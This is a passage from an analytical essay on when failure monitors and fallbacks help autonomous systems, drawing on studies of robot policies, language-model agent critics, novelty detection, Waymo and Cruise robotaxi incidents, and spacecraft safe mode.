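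Monitors did sometimes help where failures were common. When the weakened OpenVLA-OFT failed 34% of the time, a SAFE-style classifier saved 0.04 resets per task, and across the weakened conditions it did better than never intervening in three of six evaluations. But frequent failures also make false alarms more harmful, because the fresh attempt will probably fail too. At a failure rate of 58%, even a monitor that caught every failure would help only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 10%, and the progress monitor lost 0.26 resets per task.

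This matters in unfamiliar conditions, where policies tend to fail more often. The factor *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) rises from 0.16 at a failure rate of 14% to 0.52 at 34%, so an alarm that isn't worth acting on in the old building can be worth acting on in a new one. This doesn't hold if the new building looks different but the policy fails no more often there, or if the monitor's false-alarm rate rises even faster than the failure rate.

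### When failures do harm

In this model, the only consequences of a failed attempt are lost time and a reset. That is reasonable for a simulated arm that fumbles a bowl until time runs out, but the case for carrying on is much weaker for a robot that can spill acid or hit someone.

The formula can be extended to harmful failures, though the extension and its harm figures are an illustration, not results from the RESCUE study. If each failure does harm worth *h* resets, and the alarm averts that harm in a share *a* of the failures it detects, then detecting a failure saves an average of *k*(*T* − *t*) + *ah*.

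Never intervening also becomes more harmful. A robot that retries until it succeeds fails *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times per completed task on average, which adds *hp* ÷ (1 − *p*) to *C*. This makes false alarms more harmful too, because each one makes the robot start another attempt that might do harm.

Take *h* = 10 and *a* = 0.5, and leave the other figures as they were. A detected failure now saves 5.09 resets instead of 0.09. *C* rises from 0.30 to 1.89, and a false alarm costs 2.83 resets instead of 1.24. The break-even rate is

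0.159 × 0.879 × 5.09 ÷ 2.83 ≈ 0.25.

The monitor's actual rate of 7.25% is well below the 25% limit. Leaving the harm out of *C* would have given a limit of 57%, which is far too high. With *a* = 0.5, the monitor is worth using even if each failure does harm equivalent to only 1.3 resets. The advice never to intervene therefore depends on failures doing little harm.

It also depends on whether the alarm comes before the harm. With *h* still at 10, the break-even rate changes with *a* as follows.

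| Share of detected failures in which the alarm averts the harm | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the alarm always comes too late to prevent harm, the break-even rate is lower than it was for harmless failures, since interrupting good runs only creates more chances for harm. To justify a false-alarm rate of 7.25%, the alarm must avert the harm in about 14% of the failures it detects. The RESCUE experiments don't measure this share. The progress monitor raised its alarm at step 133 on average, long after most runs had become unrecoverable, but stopping a robot arm can prevent damage even when the task can no longer succeed. The calculation also assumes that the reset is harmless, which would be wrong for a drone that has to land on a road.

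### Rescued and disrupted runs

Interventions can also make a language-model agent fail at a task it would have completed. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model trained to predict failure. The critic was very accurate on held-out tasks (AUROC 0.94). When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

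As with backtracking, intervention helps only if it rescues more runs than it disrupts. Let *p* again be the failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of failing runs rescued, and *q* the share of successful runs disrupted. The condition requires *p* to be greater than *q* ÷ (*r* + *q*).

In one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed 42 without the critic. Intervention rescued 7 of those (*r* = 17%) but disrupted 11 of the 58 successes (*q* = 19%), for a net loss of 4. At these rates, intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time.

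The next table gives success rates for all three agents. The last column uses the best of four versions of the intervention, which makes the intervention look better. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks such as web research.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 55% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70% | 70% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 38% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 19% | 14% |
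| | GLM-4.7 | 34% | 31% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 47% | 17% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 6% | 9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 15% | 16% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16% | 17% |

The same critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's HotpotQA score by 26 points but didn't lower GLM-4.7's. With interventions, the share of HotpotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%. Qwen-3-8B also failed to answer a question about which *Roseanne* star is in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer immediately, but the critic triggered an intervention and the model began a search. The search triggered another intervention, and the model ran out of steps.

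Vasudev and colleagues traced every disruption they examined to the first two steps of a run, when the agent already had the right answer. (Their pooled counts are less reliable. For MiniMax-M2.1 they list 61 rescues and 62 disruptions, which can't produce losses as large as those in the table.)

The critic's accuracy made little difference to Qwen-3-8B's results on HotpotQA. In one comparison, the agent got 51% right with the critic and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but randomly timed. Intervening only after the fifth step gave 53%, still below the 57% the agent achieved without intervention. Even if a critic perfectly predicted which runs would fail and left the others untouched, the three agents would gain only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would gain 7 to 11 points, assuming a perfect judge.

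Intervention helped on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot on 50 tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, *r* was 12% and *q* was 56%. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, below the observed 89%, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain on the full set of 202 tasks. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before switching on any intervention. The pilot has to be big enough, though, because when only about one task in nine succeeds, the estimate of *q* comes from only a handful of runs.

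### A better response to the same alarm

Most of the interventions tested so far were crude, which may be why acting on alarms has rarely seemed worthwhile. A better intervention can make it worthwhile without any change to the monitor.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, showed this with programming agents that fix faults in real software. At its most sensitive setting, the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs by the agent Qwen3.6-27B. Of these, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. The team compared two ways to restart. A cold restart started from scratch, while the other gave the new run the stopped run's code edits, to use or ignore. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

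| Response to the alarm | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.6% |
| Cold restart | 23 of 114 | 22 of 80 | 66.8% |
| Restart with earlier edits | 33 of 114 | 7 of 80 | 71.8% |

Keeping the edits helped mostly by making false alarms less harmful, since a run that had been going well could continue from its earlier work. It also used 44% more computing than normal, compared with 18% more for the cold restart. A third kind of response, written advice from a stronger model during the run, raised a weaker agent's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2.

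Robots can also correct course with little disruption. Many robot policies plan dozens of actions at a time and carry them out without checking new camera images. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts what the camera should see as the arm moves and raises an alarm when the images differ too much. The policy then rewrites the rest of the plan while the arm keeps moving. In simulated runs without artificial disturbances, this raised the success rate from 61.4% to 68.9%, with a harm rate of 2.7%. A false alarm requires little more than an extra call to the policy, so the system can tolerate many more of them than if each one triggered a reset.

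The repair method also mattered. In a test with artificial disturbances, rewriting the whole remaining plan rescued 13.2% of runs and harmed 6.8%. With the same alarms, a version that kept more of the old plan when the deviation was small rescued 16.9% and harmed 2.8%.

A response also has to suit the cause of the failure. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) illustrate this with an imaginary agent that attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems, solving 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Hard problems account for 90% of its failures, so a monitor that only recognises hard problems predicts failure well, with an AUROC of 0.90. But a retry succeeds on only 10% of the failures the monitor flags, compared with 90% of those it misses.

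Their data on real programming agents are consistent with this. Failure predictors based on the agent's actions had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the same problem reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for the problem's difficulty and the model's general ability, the predictors added nothing measurable. Retries could still help, because in repeated runs by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in results came from differences between runs of the same model on the same problem. But the predictors didn't identify the runs that had gone wrong by chance. The predictors were fairly simple, and unlike Wang and colleagues' monitor, they didn't have access to the problem description.

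All these comparisons require knowing what each intervention would achieve. Researchers can restart a simulator thousands of times, and a company can run a pilot, but both cover only the conditions someone thought to include. Vasudev and colleagues expect that estimates from one kind of task probably won't carry over to another. In an unfamiliar situation, a designer may have no good estimate of the failure rate, the chance of rescue or the chance of disruption.

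Rough figures can still be enough when failures do much more harm than interruptions, or much less. A designer who believes a failure does as much harm as ten resets doesn't need to know whether the alarm averts it in 30% or 60% of cases, because both are well above the 14% required in the example. When failures do little harm and interruptions do a lot, equally rough figures are enough to justify letting the robot carry on. Precise estimates matter most between these extremes, and they are hardest to get in unfamiliar conditions.

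## Does unfamiliarity signal error?

The first disagreement among the five answers is about what an alarm means. Stopping at everything unfamiliar makes sense only if novelty predicts error well. If novelty often occurs without error, or error without novelty, a system should look for signs of error instead and continue through most surprises. Robot policies fail more often in unfamiliar conditions, but that doesn't establish how many novelty alarms would be correct, or how many errors happen where nothing looks unusual.

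### Unlike the data, or beyond the network

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) separates two things that a monitor might try to detect. An input is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training data. It is out-of-model-scope if the network gets it wrong. For a network *f*, the scope is the set of inputs *x* for which

*f*(*x*) = the correct answer for *x*,

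and a perfect monitor raises an alarm for every input outside that set and for no others.

If engineers replace the network with one that makes different mistakes, the perfect monitor changes too. A perfect novelty detector changes only when the training data does, because its definition doesn't depend on the network. It can therefore raise a false alarm when the network handles an unfamiliar input correctly. It can also miss an error on an input that closely resembles the training data, like the errors the robot policies made in the TAIL-Safe study.

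The point where "unfamiliar" begins is also unclear. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Their network classified 93.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness setting, 55.2% when they tripled it and 37.9% when they quadrupled it. No step marks the point where the photographs become unfamiliar, and a monitor that rejected every photograph at the doubled setting would mostly discard correct answers.

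One could call a set of images unfamiliar when the network's accuracy on it falls below some limit. Guérin and colleagues find this definition clear, but it applies to whole sets of images. A drone company could use it to determine that its detector has been doing badly since the snow came, but not whether the drone should trust the detector's output on the next image.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

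Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was possible because they knew which dataset each image came from. They paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes of object, three contained the familiar images after a change in brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained images altered by an attacker to fool the network. That made 27 datasets and, with two networks, 54 tests.

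With new classes, every alarm was correct, since a network trained only on cats and dogs can't correctly label a frog. But in the median test with new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of errors, and it did worse with altered images and attacks. All the missed errors were on familiar images.

The brightness figures show how this happens. Given 10,000 ordinary photographs and a brightened copy of each, the network would get 630 of the ordinary ones wrong. A perfect novelty detector would flag all the brightened copies and none of the originals, so it would miss those 630 errors. The results below follow from the published accuracies.

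| Brightness setting | Errors on the 10,000 brightened copies | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice normal | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
| Three times normal | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| Four times normal | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |

These shares depend heavily on the mix of images. Half the images in the table are unfamiliar, far more than most deployed systems encounter. If only 2% of a batch of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, all at three times normal brightness, the batch would contain about 90 errors on brightened images and 617 on ordinary ones. The perfect detector would then catch about 13% of the errors, even though a brightened image would still be seven times as likely as an ordinary one to cause an error. Unfamiliarity can therefore be a strong sign of error for an individual image and still account for few of the errors overall.

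Novelty detection also catches a smaller share of errors when the network is less accurate. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports that two similar networks classify only 73% of images correctly on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes. If 10,000 familiar images are mixed with 10,000 from new classes, such a network makes 2,700 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect novelty detector catches 79% of all errors.

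Whether to abstain on a novel image then depends on the stakes. Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2, the expected loss from answering is 0.196 at twice normal brightness, slightly less than the 0.2 from abstaining. At three times normal brightness it is 0.448, so a system that knows only how bright the image is should abstain. If an error is 50 times as bad as an abstention, the system shouldn't answer even for ordinary images, because 6.3% of those answers are wrong.

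Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on how well they detected unfamiliar images and how well they detected errors, and the two comparisons gave different results. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the network's internal features for the training images and flags any image whose features fall outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but the comparison on unfamiliar images didn't show this. A company that chose its monitor by that comparison could end up with one that catches fewer errors.

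The monitor in Outside-the-Box caught slightly more errors when it was fitted without the training images that the network had misclassified. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were right. The CIFAR10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and their features tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. Removing such images makes sense for detecting errors but not for detecting novelty, because they are training data and therefore familiar by definition.

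These experiments used small photographs and treated every misclassification as equally bad. Mistaking a wall for open sky is worse than mistaking a cat for a dog, so the percentages don't apply to a drone. But the robot studies found similar results. Their novelty monitors often flagged runs that succeeded, and how well novelty predicted failure depended on the policy.

### Limits that better algorithms can't remove

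Even if novelty and error always coincided, nobody could build a novelty detector that was perfect for every purpose, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine where the familiar ends. Every new photograph differs from every training photograph in some way, and a detector has to treat some differences as important and ignore the rest. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that even ordinary test images are almost never weighted averages of the training images, so by that standard nearly all of them would count as unfamiliar.

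Familiar examples also can't show which differences matter. Suppose all of a drone company's photographs of landing pads show dry grey concrete. A wet pad and a pad painted green both differ from them. A detector that reacts to both raises a false alarm over the paint, while one that ignores both misses the water. To react only to the water, the detector needs information that the photographs don't contain, such as an engineer's knowledge that drones slide on wet concrete.

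Familiar and unfamiliar situations can look identical. A camera image of an empty freeway lane might show an ordinary night or a lane that workers closed half a mile back, and a detector that receives only this image can't tell which. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no algorithm can learn novelty detection from familiar examples alone if it must handle every possible kind of unfamiliar data. They identified overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data as one obstacle. They also found narrower conditions under which learning is possible, so the result rules out a universal detector but not ones built for particular purposes.

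If two situations produce identical images but require different actions, an error monitor that receives only the image can't distinguish them either. Both kinds of monitor would need another source of information, such as a list of planned road closures.

### The case for novelty

Defenders of novelty detection can reasonably reply that engineers can check whether an input is unlike the training data without knowing the right answer, but usually can't check for an error without it. For example, a company can fly its drone through fog once and confirm that the novelty score rises. To measure how well a monitor catches errors in fog, the company must also find out what was actually in each image.

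Guérin and colleagues answer that researchers can easily test monitors on errors because they already have labelled datasets. This is true for conditions someone has thought to collect data on, but the datasets help much less with surprises, which are the main reason for having a monitor. Dang and colleagues point out that engineers who knew which unusual conditions to expect would normally train their network on examples of them.

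Dang and colleagues study what this means for setting the threshold. They compare thresholds tuned on familiar images alone, on familiar images plus the condition used in the test, on familiar images plus other unusual conditions, and on all of these together. A careful company could do something like the third, since it can brighten or blur its images without knowing what will go wrong. But all four need labels showing which of the network's answers were right.

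Tuning on errors can also fail badly. In 116 of 864 early trials, the chosen threshold made the monitor reject every image in the test. Dang and colleagues had picked thresholds by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of errors caught and the share of alarms that are right. They attribute the failures to an imbalance between right and wrong answers in the tuning data. For example, if 60% of the tuning answers are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything catches all the errors, and 60% of its alarms are right, which gives it a fairly high F1 of 0.75.

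The reply therefore supports a more limited use of novelty. High novelty means that the accuracy engineers measured in testing may no longer apply, not that accuracy is low. Not knowing the error rate may be reason enough to stop when an error could kill someone, but when errors do little harm, it is a better reason to collect data than to stop. A drone company could have people label its most novel images, find out which of them its detector gets wrong, and use the results to build an error monitor for next month's flights.

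Labels can also arrive late, as they do in many physical tasks. Nobody can tell a robot during a grasp whether the grasp will hold, but a second later the object is either in the gripper or on the floor. Companies can use these late labels to test and improve a monitor, as long as the first error isn't a disaster.

### Robotaxis in closed lanes

A system can also fail to react to a strange situation, a possibility that arguments about false alarms leave out. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly made this mistake in 2026, when they drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

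The most detailed account of the first incidents is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). NHTSA is the US road safety regulator, but manufacturers write these reports, so the explanation of the problem is Waymo's. In a letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA acknowledges the company's notice and asks it to check the details. Neither document contains an independent finding by NHTSA.

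According to Waymo, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began updating their software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

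On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the department's conclusion that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones where people were working. The department cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and a car involved in an incident with highway patrol vehicles the next day. Video showed that car trying to pass patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The department said these incidents came after the restrictions and fixes that followed the May events, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

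The regulator found that the danger had continued after a recall meant to remove it. It did not explain in its published statements why the software failed. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. The restriction stays in force until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

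Waymo then filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the filing on closed lanes, which lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but on 9 November three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls appear to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed, but at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

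### Was it a missed alarm?

According to Waymo's June report, the cars entered because they wrongly put avoiding other hazards first "and/or" didn't recognise the construction zone. These are different failures, and the wording "and/or" doesn't show how often each occurred.

If a car failed to recognise the zone, its detection was at fault. A novelty monitor might or might not have helped. Cones, signs and empty lanes are common on the road, but their arrangement and what it meant for the car were unusual. The same goes for an officer waving at an intersection. Cars encounter people and traffic lights all day, but the person rarely overrides the light. A monitor that compares individual objects with the training data might find nothing strange in either scene.

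If a car recognised the zone but gave priority to avoiding something else, the fault lay in its choice of response, and a more sensitive monitor might have made things worse. Suppose a car sees slow traffic ahead, treats it as the greater danger and steers through a gap in the cones. Making it more sensitive to hazards in general would give it more reasons to swerve, and swerving to avoid one hazard can take it into another.

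An earlier recall gives a clearer example of a car responding too weakly to a hazard it had detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads a car that detects a possibly impassable flooded lane "may slow but not stop".

The June remedy addressed both possible causes. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. The last measure can't help if the car doesn't detect a possible zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better, which can work even when the cameras miss the signs but would be less useful for an unplanned police roadblock.

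Much of what would explain the incidents is not public. In the June report, the fields for the cause and any warning that might occur are blank. The report doesn't indicate whether a monitor raised an alarm before the cars entered, whether the scenes had high novelty scores (or whether Waymo computes such scores), or whether any car asked a remote worker for help. One passenger in the San Francisco area told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the merge. The car may have been reacting to the closure, but we can't tell from a passenger's impression what the software detected.

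The number of closures the cars handled correctly is also missing, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate. The 13 events in the June report represent fewer than 13 independent failures. Twelve of them happened on two days, and cars that run similar software may well make the same mistake at the same closure.

The freeway restriction doesn't require a car to detect novelty. A car that never enters a freeway doesn't have to recognise a strange arrangement of cones on one, and it can check which road it is on without knowing the right response to anything it might meet there. The restriction also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well. California accepted that loss after softer measures had failed, and a cautious designer would do roughly the same for any condition in which errors keep happening and no monitor reliably predicts them.

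### What would settle the question

Engineers could measure whether unfamiliarity signals error in a particular system. For every freeway closure its cars approached, including those they handled well, Waymo would need to record how novel the scene was before the car reached the closure, whether a monitor raised an alarm, and what the car did. People could judge afterwards whether the car had entered a closed lane, so the lack of a right answer at the time would not matter.

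The counts would then have to be weighed against the downsides of intervening. Suppose a fleet approaches 1,000 closures and wrongly enters 10. A novelty monitor flags 8 of those 10 and 300 of the other 990, so only 8 of its 308 alarms are right. If each alarm makes the car leave the freeway in time, the monitor prevents 8 entries and causes 300 needless exits. It is therefore worth using if an entry is more than 37.5 times as bad as a needless exit. An entry may well be that bad when workers are in the lane. If the monitor flags only 1 of the 10 entries and the same 300 harmless closures, an entry has to be more than 300 times as bad.

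A fair test would also keep the test events out of the data used to build the monitors. Engineers could build a novelty monitor and an error monitor from data up to the end of June, fix both thresholds, and replay the recordings from October and November. If the novelty score rose well before most of the entries and stayed low at most other closures, stopping for novelty would have been a good policy on those roads. If the error monitor did clearly better, despite learning only from the spring incidents, the case for detecting errors directly would be much stronger. If both scores stayed low, the cars would need another source of information. If both rose in time but the cars drove on, the problem would lie in what happens after the alarm.

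The filings describe about 24 entries in all, many on the same few days, so a replay would give only rough estimates. Staged closures on a test track could provide more entries, if the people who lay out the cones did not also tune the monitors.

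## Is there a safe state to fall back to?

A correct alarm does little good if the system has no safe state to fall back to. The main argument for stopping is that it often keeps options open, but a stopped machine can still block a road, run out of power or get hit. People who favour a fixed fallback usually assume that a safe state exists, and the case for carrying on is strongest when there isn't one.

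A system must be able to reach a safe state without doing harm on the way. The state must stay safe for as long as the system has to wait there, and it must not depend on the part that failed. Suppose a delivery drone's camera fails over a city. A flat roof is no use if the drone has to fly through the path of a crane to reach it. Hovering is safe for only ten minutes if that is all the battery allows. And the drone can't use the failed camera to find clear ground for landing.

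### A robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, crossed a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her beneath it. She survived (Carrier Management, 2024).

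The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and Cruise (2024) published the results in a regulatory filing.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
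| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheels triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The software had detected the collision, and it used the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, picked up only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software ranked side impacts as less severe and responded to them by stopping in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

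The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on. Exponent calls the side-impact classification the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. The software needed the pedestrian's location. Recognising her more reliably as a pedestrian would not have helped, because the software already treated everything except vehicles as a person when it chose a response to a collision.

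Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. A much cruder signal, the left rear wheel turning by a different amount from the others, put the car into a degraded state that required it to stop. The safety engineer Philip Koopman writes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that if it had not stopped then, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

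Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data, and the published version of its review leaves out many technical details. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, points out that the law firm whose report accompanied the review had both Cruise and GM as clients. But the review's most relevant conclusion here is unfavorable to Cruise: an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

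The problem was moving to the side of the road, even though that may well have been a good place for an empty car. The car began to pull over only a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and shouldn't move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. The staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have blocked the lane for a few seconds longer.

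Cruise had reasons to get its cars out of the way quickly. San Francisco had complained about Cruise cars that failed in travel lanes and stayed there until a crew retrieved them (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). Koopman speculates that such criticism might lead designers to favour pulling over. In the recall of 950 vehicles that followed, Cruise told NHTSA that its software could choose to pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

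### Safe mode in deep space

Stopping works much better for a spacecraft travelling between planets. When its computer detects a problem it can't resolve, the computer can put the craft into safe mode. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines safe mode as a state in which the craft turns off whatever it doesn't need and holds an orientation that keeps it powered, at a stable temperature and able to receive commands from Earth.

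NASA's Jupiter probe Juno entered safe mode during its 71st close approach to the planet and later resumed normal work, according to SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025). When it entered safe mode on an earlier occasion, it switched off its scientific instruments and turned its solar panels towards the Sun. Inverse's *NASA Unsure Why the Troubled Juno Mission Went Into Safe Mode* reported at the time that the team didn't know the cause. The team had time to investigate because the response is the same for many different faults.

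Pujari and colleagues used a database of 240 such events on 21 interplanetary craft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. In their fitted distributions, events average 245 days apart and recovery averages about 56 hours, so a typical craft spends about 1% of its time in safe mode. Laipert (2025), in *Optimizing Low-Thrust Trajectories for Multiple Missed Thrust Events*, calls the anomalies that cause safe mode routine and unavoidable.

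Much of this success comes from the surroundings. A craft coasting between planets isn't in anyone's way, and sunlight can power it for as long as its panels face the Sun. Engineers also design for a long wait. Under NASA guidance, the safe state should be able to last until the craft's planned contacts with Earth, typically 14 days, which is six times as long as the average recovery. Under the simpler of Pujari and colleagues' models, fewer than one recovery in a thousand takes longer than 14 days. The craft should also be able to handle another fault while it waits because, as NASA notes, an operator's mistake may have put it into safe mode.

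Missions have still lost craft this way. doc.surf's *Safe mode in spacecraft* lists Mars Global Surveyor, whose batteries overheated in 2006 because the craft faced the wrong way in safe mode. It also lists the solar observatory SOHO, which took four months to return to normal operations in 1998. Recovery times don't measure how often such losses happen, because a craft that never recovers has no recovery time.

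Safe mode also interrupts the mission. Some spacecraft have low-thrust electric engines that must run for weeks or months at a stretch, and these engines produce no thrust in safe mode. Laipert's method designs routes that allow for several of these outages. Like Fallback-Safe MPC, it restricts what the craft does beforehand so that stopping remains an option later.

### When a spacecraft can't wait

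A craft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit. If it turns to face the Sun and waits 56 hours for help, it will fly past the planet. A lander falling through an atmosphere can't wait at all. In both cases the next safe state comes after the manoeuvre, so the best fallback is usually to finish the manoeuvre.

Engineers therefore treat these periods differently. *Fault Protection* (1995), which describes practice at JPL, the NASA laboratory behind many planetary missions, states that automatic fault protection should mainly aim to put the spacecraft in a safe state where it can still receive commands, except during critical events. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines these as sequences that must succeed for a mission to reach its goals, and describes them as especially important when a step is irreversible. If people on Earth can't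 intervene in time, NASA wants the spacecraft to restore the functions it needs and complete the event by itself.

Engineers suppressed safe mode while the Cassini probe entered orbit around Saturn. The asteroid probe NEAR shows the danger of leaving it on. According to doc.surf, NEAR went into safe mode during its first attempt to enter orbit around Eros in December 1998, then tumbled out of control, and its operators nearly lost it. (The tumbling could have had other causes, so the case doesn't prove that carrying on would have worked.)

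New Horizons had both kinds of response available on its way to Pluto. It entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its closest approach. NASA traced the event to a timing flaw in the craft's commands and found no hardware or software fault. The Space Review reported that the mission lost nearly three days of observations, but that its chief scientist put the weighted scientific loss at far less than 1% because the craft was still more than ten million kilometres from Pluto. If those three days had been centred on 14 July, the mission would have lost its flyby observations.

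For the flyby itself, the team had arranged a different fallback. If something went wrong, the craft would switch to a backup computer, signal for help and keep carrying out its commands. Recovery would take about 7 minutes. The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* explains that the team allowed for this interruption by scheduling every observation needed for the most important results more than once, far enough apart that a single restart couldn't spoil every attempt.

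### Robotaxis with flat batteries

A car waiting in traffic has a much smaller reserve. After San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, some Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge in the gridlock and stopped in the road. People saw them sit still for up to 20 minutes, and Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and remove them (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The article relies on news reports and social media posts, and doesn't give the number of cars or their charge when the jam began.

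Nothing in it indicates that an alarm had made the cars stop. They were waiting in traffic. But a car that stops because of an alarm can also run out of charge, since its computers and sensors keep using energy while it waits for help. Each dead car also makes the jam worse, which delays the people coming to move it and drains the batteries of the cars behind. A fleet could reduce the risk by sending cars to charge while they still have enough energy for a long delay.

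### Two guidance units with the same flaw

A backup can't provide a safe state if the original fault disables it too. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up for this reason about 39 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It measured its orientation and movement with two guidance units that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened.

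1. Each unit was still running a routine that aligned its sensors before launch. The routine served no purpose after lift-off, but it ran for about 40 seconds of flight because the older Ariane 4 had needed this.
2. The routine produced a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and tried to store it as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion caused an error.
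3. The backup unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any error of this kind.
4. The active unit hit the same error one data cycle later, within 72 milliseconds, and also shut down.
5. The main flight computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, air pressure tore off its boosters, and its self-destruct system fired.

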